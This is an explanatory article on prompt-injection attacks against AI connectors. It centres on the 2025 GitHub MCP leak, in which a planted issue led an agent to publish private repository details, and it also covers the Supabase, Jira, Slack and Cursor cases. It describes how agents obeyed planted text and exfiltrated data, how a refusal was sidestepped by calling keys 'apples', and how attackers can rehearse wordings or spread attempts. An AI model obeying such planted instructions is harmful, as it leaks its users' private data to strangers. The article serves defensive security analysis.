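# AI connectors that read untrusted text, hold private data and can publish it: the GitHub MCP server and leaks inside one integration

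## How an agent uses GitHub, and what a data leak requires

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. The GitHub MCP server is the company's own program for connecting AI models to the site. Through it, a model can read text that strangers posted, open a user's private files and publish to public pages. Security researchers showed in May 2025 that a single connection of this kind can leak private data without help from any other. It is harder to say whether an analysis of the connections between tools would detect this risk, because the answer depends on how the analysis maps them.

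### Repositories, issues and pull requests

The basic unit on GitHub is the repository, which holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. According to GitHub's *About repositories*, everyone on the internet can access a public repository, while a private one is accessible only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organization owns it, certain members of that organization. Many developers keep both kinds under one account, such as a free software library and an employer's product code.

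To report a bug or request a feature, a user opens an issue, which is a titled post with a comment thread. To propose a code change, a user opens a pull request, which is a request to merge changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. An outsider usually edits a fork (a separate copy of the repository) and then opens a pull request to the original project. The maintainers decide whether to merge it, but on a public project anyone can see the pull request as soon as it is opened, even if it is never merged.

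Outsiders can write in both places because open-source projects depend on them. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access can open an issue if the repository has issues enabled. In the forum thread *What access permission is needed to create a Pull Request*, a user quotes GitHub's documentation as allowing anyone with read permission to create a pull request.

| Action | Public repository | Private repository |
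|---|---|---|
| Read files, issues and pull requests | Anyone | People with access |
| Open an issue | Anyone with an account, unless an administrator restricts it | People with access |
| Open a pull request | Anyone with an account, usually from a fork, unless a maintainer restricts it | People with access |
| Change the files directly | People with write access | People with write access |

The restrictions in the table are recent. In February 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers turn pull requests off or limit them to collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a similar limit for issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). Administrators have to turn these restrictions on, and a project that wants bug reports from its users has a good reason not to.

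### One request, from prompt to reply

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is one function, such as listing issues or opening a pull request. The model only generates text, so an application around it has to turn that text into action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting such applications to tools. The application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, is called the host, and the program that offers the tools is called the server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and over 950 servers in the company's directory of connectors. A connector in this sense is a whole integration with one service, usually one MCP server offering many tools under one credential.

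Suppose a developer has connected the GitHub server and types "look at the open issues" for a public project. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, with GitHub's tools as the example.

1. Before the developer types anything, the host asks the server for its tools with a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a name, a description and a list of accepted arguments for each one. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry that the model can use.
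2. The model receives the developer's sentence and generates a tool call: `list_issues`, with the owner's name, the repository's name and the state "open". Without that last argument the tool returns closed issues too.
3. The host intercepts the call and sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server passes the query on to GitHub together with an access token, a string of characters that proves on whose behalf it is asking.
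4. GitHub returns the issues, and the host adds their text to the conversation.
5. The model continues from the longer conversation. It may call `issue_read` to fetch the comments under one of the bug reports, or it may write its reply to the developer.

By step 5, the developer's request and the strangers' posts are in the same conversation. Here, a session means one run of an agent in which everything it reads shares a context. Older versions of MCP used the word for the state of a connection between client and server. GitHub (2026) removed its store of those sessions to support the July 2026 version of the protocol. That change makes servers easier to scale but does not affect which texts share the model's context. MCP does not cover how the host manages that context.

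The developer made one decision in this sequence, and the model made the rest. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the application show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent data theft. Practice varies, and in a March 2026 post on tool labels, the protocol's maintainers observed that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

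### What the GitHub server offers, and what its token opens

The server's documentation for version 1.4.0, from June 2026, lists 83 distinct tools (GitHub, 2026). Some read code, commits, issues, pull requests, discussions, build logs, security alerts and the user's notifications. Others create, change and delete files, start new repositories, open and merge pull requests, post comments, and publish snippets of text called gists. The version that GitHub hosts adds four more tools. A user who changes no settings gets 41 tools, covering repositories, issues, pull requests, users and basic context. Judging by their descriptions, 16 of those 41 create or alter something.

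An agent can perform more operations than the server has tools, because GitHub (2025) has been merging related tools into larger ones that take the operation as an argument. This shortens the list the model has to process. For instance, `pull_request_read` now covers nine operations, including fetching the changed lines and reviewers' comments. Since January 2026, the server has also filtered its tools by the permissions of the user's token, so two users with different tokens may see different lists (GitHub, 2026).

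That token matters more than the list. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token allows everything its owner can do, except what the owner withheld when creating it. A classic token, one of two types, gives access to every repository in the owner's personal account and every one the owner can access in an organization. The owner can limit it only by choosing "scopes", which are broad categories of permission. The relevant scope here is `repo`, which, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, grants full read and write access to public and private repositories. A narrower scope, `public_repo`, covers only public ones.

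Yet GitHub's documentation lists the `repo` scope for 38 of the 41 default tools, including the tool for listing issues, though one of the 38 accepts an alternative. `repo` also comes first in the documentation's short list of minimum scopes. A developer who follows that list so that an agent can sort bug reports on a public project therefore also gives the agent access to private code.

The second type, the fine-grained token, lets its owner choose individual repositories, and GitHub recommends it whenever possible. But users cannot use it to contribute to public repositories where they are not members, and it cannot cover several organizations at once, so people who contribute to other people's projects still need a classic token. Even the narrowest fine-grained token can read every public repository on GitHub, including whatever strangers have posted there.

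The tools themselves also do not separate public and private repositories. `list_issues` and `get_file_contents` both take the owner and the repository as arguments, which the model fills in for each call. Those two arguments and the token's permissions determine whether a call reads public or private content.

### Why text in an issue can steer the agent

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the agent plants instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. On GitHub, the attacker only has to open an issue containing the instructions, which the agent fetches when a developer later asks it to look at the issues.

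In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) attributes the attack to the same property that makes language models useful, their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language. The application joins text from every source into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack on databases that works when programmers fail to keep a query separate from the values a visitor typed into a form. Databases can maintain that separation, but language models have no equivalent, since an issue that describes a bug and an issue that gives orders are both English prose.

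Not every attack succeeds. The same model may ignore a planted instruction on one run and obey it on the next, and a developer can make obedience less likely by warning the model in advance. But Willison argues that an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets past a defence that usually works. He also criticises filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security he considers that "a failing grade". Nine months later, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol likewise said that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

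In December 2025, GitHub added an optional filter for outsiders' posts. It warned at the time that an agent working with public repositories may encounter content from people without push access (permission to change the project's files), and that malicious content could influence the agent's behaviour (GitHub, 2025).

### Source, private-data holder, sink

An agent that obeys a stranger's instruction may do nothing worse than write a silly reply. For the stranger to get private data, the agent's tools must together fill three roles.

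A source is a tool or connector whose output can contain text written by an attacker. `issue_read` is a source when the agent uses it on a public repository. A private-data holder returns data that the attacker isn't allowed to see, as `get_file_contents` does when it reads a file in a private repository. A sink can put data where the attacker can read it. A tool that can email the attacker is a sink, and so are `create_pull_request` and `add_issue_comment` when the target is public, because the attacker can visit the page.

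Willison calls the combination of all three in one agent the lethal trifecta. He applied the term to GitHub's server on 26 May 2025 and explained it in full on 16 June, listing "access to your private data", "exposure to untrusted content" and the "ability to externally communicate" in a way that could be used to steal the data. He wrote that an attacker "can easily trick" an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. His examples of earlier attacks on commercial products go back to ChatGPT in April 2023 and include Slack, Google Bard and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fix is hard to apply to a connector that users want because it lets an agent post to GitHub.

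A leak is possible once all three roles are filled. For one to happen, the agent must read the planted text, follow it, obtain the private data and write that data somewhere the attacker can see, all within one session and without the user stopping it. The order can vary a little. If the developer asked about private code earlier in the session, the data is already in the model's context, and the planted instruction only has to get the agent to publish it.

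A leak can happen even when GitHub's access controls work correctly. GitHub checks each request separately, and the token's owner is allowed both to read the private file and to comment on the public issue, so GitHub has no reason to refuse either request. But the owner never agreed to publish the file's contents in that comment.

Willison had expected the combination to come from users who connected several servers, one with private data, another that exposed the model to malicious text and perhaps a third that could send data out. But in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he noted that GitHub's server "combines all three ingredients in a single package". (His June essay says "single tool", meaning the whole server rather than one of its functions.) In March 2026 the MCP maintainers still emphasized the risk of mixing servers, writing that risk is a property "of the session, not of any single server".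 That is sound advice for someone who has connected several servers, but if a developer connects only GitHub's, with a token that carries the `repo` scope, its default tools already combine all three ingredients.

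## The May 2025 leak from private repositories

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published the attack that Willison covered the same day. They planted an issue in a public repository and asked an agent to deal with the open issues there. The agent collected facts from private repositories under the same account and published them in a pull request.

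### The attack, call by call

The researchers used a demonstration account named `ukend0464`. It had one public repository, `pacman`, with a simple version of the arcade game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive details about the account's supposed owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's MCP server, using a token that gave access to both public and private repositories.

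They then opened an issue on `pacman`, as any stranger could have done. It was written in ordinary, visible English and read like a slightly odd feature request. In it, they praised the project, complained that its author was too little known, and asked for the README (the file that introduces a project to visitors) to include more about the author and the author's other work. They also said the author had no objection.

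The user's request was harmless. They asked Claude to look at the issues in "my open source repo pacman" and "address them", according to the copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The agent then went through three stages.

| Stage | Server tool for the job | What moved | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issues on `pacman` | `list_issues` | The stranger's text entered the session | Source |
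| Read the account's private repositories | `get_file_contents` | Private names and facts entered the session | Private-data holder |
| Propose a new README for `pacman` | `create_pull_request` | Private facts went onto a public page | Sink |

The pull request contained the name of a private repository, Jupiter Star, and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Willison drew attention to the repository names, which the agent had included because the issue asked for a list of everything else the author was working on. The README did not change, but the pull request was already visible to everyone, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Beurer-Kellner linked to the agent's reply to the issue, whose eagerness he found hilarious.

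Many retellings shorten the user's request to "look at the issues", but the user asked the agent to address them. A user who asks for that expects the agent to change files and open pull requests. The last call in the sequence was therefore the kind the user had asked for, in the repository the user had named, but its contents were wrong.

GitHub's tools worked as documented in the attack. It also differed in this way from the "tool poisoning" that Invariant had described earlier, where an attacker tampers with the tools a server offers. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner use the term "toxic agent flow" for a sequence like this one, in which an injection sets off a harmful series of tool calls.

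### What one staged run can show

One successful demonstration is enough to prove that the leak was possible with a real server, a real client and a leading model of the time. The researchers published the issue, the pull request and a full trace of the session so others could inspect them.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often such an attack would work. The account was staged, and the researchers wrote both the private data and the issue. They used one client, Claude Desktop, and one model, Claude 4 Opus. They did not report a success rate or how many wordings they tried before one worked. In their post, they call the injection "relatively simplistic", which suggests that they did not have to search for long, but this is too vague to estimate either figure.

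The post nevertheless claims that the problem affects any agent that uses the GitHub server, whatever the model. It argues from the design that any agent with the same token and tools can read untrusted text, access private data and publish that data. This shows that other agents have the same opportunity to leak, but only testing can show whether a given model would follow the injected instructions, and the post contains no tests of other models. It also says that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, without naming any or giving results.

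GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* provides some support for the wider claim. In it, a GitHub security researcher describes planting instructions in GitHub issues and asking the agent in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, about them. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could all be misled into doing something other than what the user had asked, though they often ignored a planted instruction at first and the researcher had to adjust the wording. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, "but even it can be reliably tricked". The experiments targeted the editor's own tools and sent data out by other routes, so they do not reproduce the `pacman` leak. They do show that the first stage, in which text from an issue takes control of the agent, can happen with more than one client and with models from more than one company.

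### Who was at fault

Invariant's post calls the finding a "critical vulnerability" in the GitHub MCP server, but later says that the server's code has no flaw, that the problem is architectural, and that GitHub alone cannot fix it by changing the server. Both statements can be true if "vulnerability" means any weakness an attacker can use. But security teams usually expect a vulnerability to have an owner who can repair it, and much of the dispute that followed was about who that owner was.

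The harshest criticism, flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, blames the user. (RBAC is role-based access control, a standard way of assigning permissions.) It argues that the attack works only if the token covers far more than the task requires and the user has turned off the approval prompts or approves them unread. Its proposed fix is a fine-grained token limited to the repositories the agent needs, which GitHub already offered for free. The essay also objects to a vendor announcing a crisis and selling the remedy. Several programmers on Hacker News also blamed the user. One said the finding resembled about 80% of the bug reports he received at work, which amounted to the claim that an attacker who obtains someone's authority can use it.

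The critics are right that a token limited to `pacman` would have prevented the leak in the demonstration. GitHub would have refused the agent's requests for the private files, and nothing private would have reached the session. The analogy with stolen authority is weaker, because the attacker never obtained the token and never had permission to read anything private. Other commenters recognized an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the user gave the agent access, and a stranger directed it.

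Beurer-Kellner conceded in the thread that over-broad tokens were part of the problem, but said that people want general agents they do not have to unlock one repository at a time, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model. One participant admitted to giving up on finding the right combination of permissions and worrying about the result ever since. Another had created a second GitHub account so that Google's coding agent could see only certain repositories, although a reply pointed him to a setting that did the same thing. These are anecdotes, but GitHub's own documentation lists the broad `repo` scope first, so a user who chooses it is hardly reckless.

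Others thought GitHub should have built the server to prevent the leak. One commenter said the server should never allow a mix of public and private repositories, and another suggested that it ask the user before any write to a public one. A third asked how a server could know that two separate tool calls were related.

GitHub could block this route if its server can tell which calls belong to the same session. Invariant's post recommends confining an agent to one repository per session, a rule that works by comparing the owner and repository named in successive calls. GitHub's server receives those same arguments, and GitHub knows which repositories are private. But GitHub could not stop an agent that reads a private file through GitHub and sends it out through an email connector, because its server never receives the second call. Invariant's claim that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem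 is therefore sound for agents in general, but too strong for the leak it demonstrated.

heise online also faulted the protocol, which it said took no account of security and gave poor guidance on authentication. Better authentication would not have helped here, since the agent was using the owner's valid token, as intended.

Invariant had a commercial interest in what was blamed for the leak. Its post credits the discovery to the company's own analyser, recommends two of its products, Guardrails and MCP-scan, and invites readers to join a security programme. It says that ordinary token permissions "often impose rigid constraints" and presents Guardrails as more effective. The leak itself left public traces and is not in doubt, but Invariant's interest is a reason to discount the word "critical" and the post's brisk treatment of token permissions, which are free. Some of the criticism was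 careless too. flyingpenguin attributes to Invariant a claim about "14k+ users", but the post said that the server's repository had 14,000 stars, which are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users.

GitHub seems never to have answered the post directly. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a retelling by the makers of a program that records agents' tool calls, found no response from the company. It also reports that the leak has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. In August 2025 a user filed a reproduction of the attack as issue 844 in the server's repository, and the issue went stale without an official reply.

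GitHub's position has to be inferred from what it built afterwards. On 13 August 2025, it announced that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, and block any call that contained one unless the user chose to let it through. Much like Invariant, GitHub warned that public issues and comments can carry instructions that trick an agent into giving credentials away. It also acknowledged that the scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks" and advised users to choose tokens with as few permissions as possible. The scan would have let the `pacman` pull request through, because a salary and a plan to emigrate are private but are not the kind of secrets a scanner looks for.

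In December 2025 GitHub's server began stripping invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in code blocks from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. GitHub's example of a hidden instruction is a request for a list of the user's private repositories, which is close to the request in the `pacman` issue. But the text of that issue was not hidden, so the server would have left it intact. GitHub released a filter for outsiders' posts at the same time, which addresses the cause more directly, but the user has to switch it on.

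GitHub's actions leave some of the work of preventing leaks to the server and some to the user who chooses the token. GitHub's researcher also attributed part of the problem to the models, writing that Visual Studio Code cannot control their inability to separate instructions from other people's data. Dividing responsibility this way is more reasonable than blaming any one of the culprits proposed in May 2025. A narrow token was the quickest fix available to this user, but it does not help someone whose task involves both a private repository and a public one.

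### What an approval prompt would have caught

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which in principle gives them several chances to stop the leak. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* acknowledges that developers can avoid the attack if they check the agent's actions carefully. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner counter that many users, though they don't give a figure, choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

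A user who read the prompts would have seen two warnings among a number of routine requests. The request to list the issues on `pacman` was what the user had asked for. The next requests gave a fairly clear warning because they named private repositories that had no obvious connection with a Pac-Man game, and this was the best moment to refuse. The final request proposed a pull request on `pacman`, which the user was expecting, so to catch the leak at that point the user had to read the proposed text closely and notice the salary in it.

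The clear warning is also easy to lose, because `get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories. If a developer tires of confirming it for public code and approves it permanently, the approval also covers private code when the client saves it under the tool's name. Herkos likewise points out that checking tool names against a list of permitted tools lets the whole attack through, because the user had legitimately allowed every tool it uses.

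GitHub's researcher calls confirmation the "primary defense" against injection in Visual Studio Code, but also says that asking about every call would be tedious. At the time, the editor ran some of its standard tools without asking but always asked before running a tool from an MCP server. According to VS Code's current documentation, however, even the manual setting does not prompt the user for every action, because rules and saved approvals can let calls through.

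DevClass describes the result as confirmation fatigue, and notes that an approval prompt protects only users who check every detail of the action. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read freely and require manual approval for anything that writes to a public page. In the demonstration, that would have left the user with a handful of decisions, all about text about to be published. The protection would still have depended on the user reading a pull request closely before publishing it, which is the sort of work the agent was meant to spare them.

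flyingpenguin is right that an attentive user could have stopped this leak at the approval prompt, and someone who runs an agent twice a week may well be attentive. But the prompts are unreliable for someone who runs one all day, and nobody is there to answer them when an agent works overnight.

### Better models, and attackers who try again

Claude 4 Opus is now an old model, and its successors are much harder to fool. If models stopped following planted instructions, one connector could safely read untrusted text, hold private data and publish. Developers now measure how often models follow such instructions and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

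In an indirect prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, The Decoder reports. The figures were 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browsing.

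Tests of coding agents are closer to the `pacman` case. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the wording in response to earlier failures. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

These figures date from the middle of 2026, and newer models have come out since. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November system card for Anthropic's latest models, which still has a separate section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, but a jailbreak is an attack by the user, so this doesn't establish how the model handles a stranger's text in a GitHub issue.

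Willison's warning about attackers who keep rewording their instructions can be quantified. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This formula uses the rate for one attempt, so the Gray Swan result has to be converted first. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^15 equal to 2.0% gives p of about 0.13%. The table compares that rate with two higher ones, 0.41% (taking the coding figure as the chance for a single attempt) and a round 2%.

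| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | 49% |
| 0.41% | 4.0% | 34% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as an older result shows. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as an agent operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach about 79% by the eighth attempt. In the tests, it was 78.6% by the 200th attempt without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

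Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others hard. If attacks always succeed in two of ten scenarios and never in the other eight, the average success rate is 20% on the first attempt and still 20% on the thousandth. When scenarios differ in this way, the formula gives an upper limit. For Opus 5, the success rate within 100 attempts would lie between the 2.0% measured at 15 attempts and the table's 13%. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed that limit, because later attempts would be better.

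A stranger can easily open several GitHub issues that each word the attack differently, and the agent may read them all each time a maintainer sends it through the list. But two hundred strange issues on one small project would attract attention, and the maintainer would delete them. An attacker has two better options than opening that many issues.

One is to spread the attempts over many projects. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success, posting a single issue on each of 1,000 projects whose maintainers run exposed agents would produce at least one leak about 74% of the time. Each maintainer faces little risk, but the attacker can succeed with a leak from any of them.

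The attacker can instead rehearse on a private copy of the same arrangement, with the same model and the same public server, testing wordings until one works. Nobody else sees the failed attempts. A commenter on Hacker News explained that this works well against language models because a few models serve most users, each conversation starts afresh, and a wording that works on a model at one company will usually work on it at another. GitHub's researcher added that in 2025 Visual Studio Code set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, making a successful injection easier to repeat. The average success rate in a benchmark greatly understates the chance that a rehearsed wording will work.

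A measured rate of zero does not rule this out. If no attack succeeds in any of 129 scenarios, and they are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Opus 4.6 also scored zero, over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. The later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on a coding test with adaptive attacks, so a score of zero may depend on the test as much as on the model.

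Fable 5 has also failed outside these benchmarks. The security vendor Reco placed a false routing note inside a customer record and asked an agent running the model to deal with that customer. The agent's standing instructions told it to treat text in records as data and never to obey it. It followed the note anyway and looked up another company's deals, which were unrelated to the task. Reco sells protection against such failures, and this is a single case with no failure rate. The agent also did not send the data to an outsider. But like the agent in the `pacman` demonstration, it followed planted text and fetched private data, and with a tool that could write to a public page, it could also have published that data.

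## What it means for one connector to fill all three roles

Willison's essay used "single tool" to mean GitHub's whole server, which contains dozens of tools. The phrase better fits some database connectors, which have one function that runs any query. Both kinds of connector leak data in much the same way but need different defences, so it matters which one a writer means.

### Three conditions, for one attacker

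A connector's roles depend on who the attacker is. An employee without access to the payroll repository can still post in the company's internal issue tracker, so the tracker is a source of untrusted text if that employee is the attacker. It isn't one if the attacker is a stranger who can't post there. The roles also depend on the connector's credential and settings, which determine what the agent can reach. An exact definition therefore has to specify one attacker and one connector as its user has set it up.

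Let R be the places the connector's tools can read and W the places where they can put data. Let r and w be the places the attacker can read and write. A place can be an issue, a database row, a mailbox or the visitor log of the attacker's web server. The connector fills all three roles for that attacker when every condition in the table holds.

| Role | Condition | In the `pacman` leak |
|---|---|---|
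| Source | R and w overlap | The issues on `pacman` |
| Private-data holder | R contains something outside r | The private repositories |
| Sink | W and r overlap | Pull requests on `pacman` |

All three roles must apply to the same attacker, or to attackers working together. If customers can submit a form but only staff can see what the agent posts, the connector has no sink that a customer could use.

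*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the app database company Supabase, restates Willison's trifecta more loosely, as a model that interprets natural language, autonomous tool calling and access to private data. This definition covers any assistant that can open its owner's calendar, even if outsiders can't send it text or receive data from it.

### Several tools, one tool or one call

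In the GitHub MCP server, no single tool fills all three roles, but `issue_read` fills two. It is a source when its arguments name a public repository and a private-data holder when they name a private one. To publish anything, the agent needs another tool, such as `add_issue_comment`. A user who switches off the writing tools by name therefore removes the sink but can still read issues.

Nobody can divide a general-purpose tool in this way. Supabase's MCP server includes `execute_sql`, which runs raw SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One query can read customers' messages, another can read a table of passwords, and a third can write to a page that customers see. The tool's name is the same each time, so only the text of the query shows which role it is filling. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, `execute-command`, which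 runs commands on the user's computer. An agent can use it to download a web page, print a configuration file containing access keys and upload those keys to an attacker's site.

The third case, a single call that does everything, is rarer than the phrase "single tool" suggests. An injection works by changing what the model does next, so one call must return the planted text before it can influence another. With SQL, two calls are enough. The first returns the attacker's message, and the second can copy a private table straight into the reply, because one SQL statement can read from a table and insert the result into another. The private data then never enters the model's context, so a filter that scans the conversation for secrets would find the command but not the data.

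A single tool call can fill all three roles only if it starts a second model. GitHub's server has a tool that does this, `assign_copilot_to_issue`, which is outside the default set and assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. GitHub describes the tool's optional instructions as guidance beyond the issue body, so Copilot also works from the body, which a stranger may have written and the first agent may never have read. What could leak then depends on Copilot's access, which the first agent's list of tools doesn't show.

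### Services that produce the combination

A connector fills all three roles when outsiders can write to a service, the same service stores private data, outsiders can read part of the service, and one credential covers all three areas. The first three conditions hold for almost any product that an organization uses both to deal with the public and to keep its own records. The fourth is a choice about access, and it is easy to make because employees have always needed a login that covers both the public and private areas.

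The table applies the definition to six cases, with an outsider as the attacker.

| Connector | Source | Private-data holder | Sink | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, for a user who owns only private repositories | Yes, through other people's public repositories | Yes | Depends on the token | Depends on the token |
| Email account | Yes, anyone can send a message | Yes, the rest of the mailbox | Yes, outgoing mail | Yes |
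| Customer-facing Jira desk | Yes, customers' tickets | Yes, internal tickets and those of other customers | Yes, replies to the customer | Yes |
| Slack workspace | Only if outsiders' text gets in, for example from guests | Yes, private channels and messages | Yes, if link previews contact outside sites | Sometimes |
| Supabase database behind an app | Yes, if the app stores what users write | Yes, other tables | Yes, if the app shows users what the agent writes | Usually, unless read-only |
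| Web-fetch tool | Yes, any page | No | Yes, through the address it requests | No |

The first row is less safe than it looks. A user who owns only private repositories may still send the agent to a public one, perhaps to look up a bug in a library, and this exposes the agent to strangers' text. If the user has a classic token with the `repo` scope, the agent can also comment on that public project, so the connector fills all three roles. A fine-grained token limited to the private repositories would block the comment, but the agent may still be able to publish elsewhere. For instance, the server's `create_gist` tool can create a public gist if the user has enabled that group of tools and granted the permission.

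The sink in Slack, a workplace chat service, is harder to spot because there may be no channel that an outsider can read. But when someone posts a link, Slack's servers visit the address to build a preview. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* identified this as a leak in a Slack connector that Anthropic published as an example and no longer maintains. NVD's official record, *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*, explains that an attacker can manipulate an agent into posting a link with private data embedded in the address. Slack's preview program then sends that data to the attacker's site, even if nobody clicks the link.

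A web-fetch tool is a sink for the same reason, since a site's owner can see every address requested from it. A tool that reads only public pages has no private data to send, but it becomes dangerous once something else in the session holds some.

### Demonstrations on Supabase and Jira

In mid-2025 a team at the security company General Analysis showed that a Supabase connector could leak an app's private tables. In the scenario Willison describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks the AI code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The attacker has filed one containing instructions for Cursor to read a table named `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. If Cursor complies, the attacker can open the ticket and read them.

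Cursor could read that table because it was using a database role exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. Supabase objected that MCP does not bypass those rules, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both points are correct, and the data leaked without any failure of access control, as it did on GitHub.

Supabase also said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. It had at first disputed the demonstration's set-up, arguing that a careful team would not connect an agent to a live database full of customer records. It dropped that objection because many people who build apps by prompting an AI have no separate test database. The scenario is therefore more realistic than its staging suggests, although the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. Supabase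 now recommends making the connector read-only and limiting it to one project. Without the project limit, the agent can reach every project in the organization.

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (19 June 2025), Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the security company Cato Networks described a similar attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's software for support desks. In their demonstration, an outsider submits a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer handles the ticket with Claude, connected through Atlassian's MCP server, and Claude follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions. It fetches internal data and writes it back into the ticket. The outsider never has direct access to the MCP server.

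The researchers gave no success rate, and like Invariant they recommended their employer's product as protection. But the attack's design is easy to check against the definition, and Willison called it the classic trifecta in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. He also quoted Atlassian's assurance that its server keeps data secure and within permissions. The server did stay within permissions throughout the demonstration, because the engineer was allowed both to read the internal data and to answer the ticket. In a note to customers about MCP, Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks of letting agents act on people's behalf.

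In each demonstration, a single support ticket was both the source of the untrusted text and the sink through which private data could leak. Companies and outsiders use support tickets to write to each other, so a company cannot close the sink completely without also stopping the agent from answering customers.

### A Jira ticket that needed other tools

Jira also appears in a case where different tools filled the roles. In August 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* showed that a ticket could make Cursor leak secrets from a developer's computer. Some companies automatically copy customers' emails into Jira, so an outsider could plant the ticket by emailing the support address.

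Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) reports that Cursor refused a ticket asking for API keys, the passwords that programs use, but complied with one asking for "apples". The ticket defined apples as long strings beginning with the same characters as many login tokens. In a second test, the researcher called cloud-service credentials "waffles". Cursor found them and prepared to send them out, but the last request needed her approval because she had turned off automatic approval as a precaution.

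In this attack, the Jira connector supplied the untrusted text. The secrets were in local files, which Cursor opened with its built-in tools. Cursor could then send them out by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the secret in the address. Zenity Labs pointed out that a comment on the Jira ticket would also work for sending them out, particularly at companies that copy such comments back to the customer. Even then, the private data would have come from outside Jira.

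The developer could have prevented this leak by keeping the agent away from files that contained secrets. That would not have helped the support engineer in Waizel and colleagues' demonstration, because the private data was also in Jira. An investigator who finds the planted text in a Jira ticket therefore has to trace where the private data came from and how it left before blaming the Jira connector for the whole leak.

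### Does the risk belong to the connector or the session?

The developers of Cursor and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) disagree about whether the risk lies in individual servers or in the session as a whole. When Zenity reported its attack in June 2025, the Cursor team replied that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk, and told users to review each one before installing it. But Cursor's own tools filled two of the three roles in that attack. The MCP maintainers argue that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on the agent's other tools. One of their examples combines a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

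The maintainers' view explains the Cursor case much better. A reviewer who looked only at the Jira server would have found a source and perhaps a sink, but not the files on the developer's computer. To see the full risk, the reviewer would have had to look at everything the agent could use.

Their argument is weaker when one connector fills all three roles. Adding other tools to a session cannot remove a role, so every session that runs the connector with the same credential and settings has all three, unless something outside the connector blocks its calls. Someone installing the connector can therefore identify the risk without knowing how anyone will use it later.

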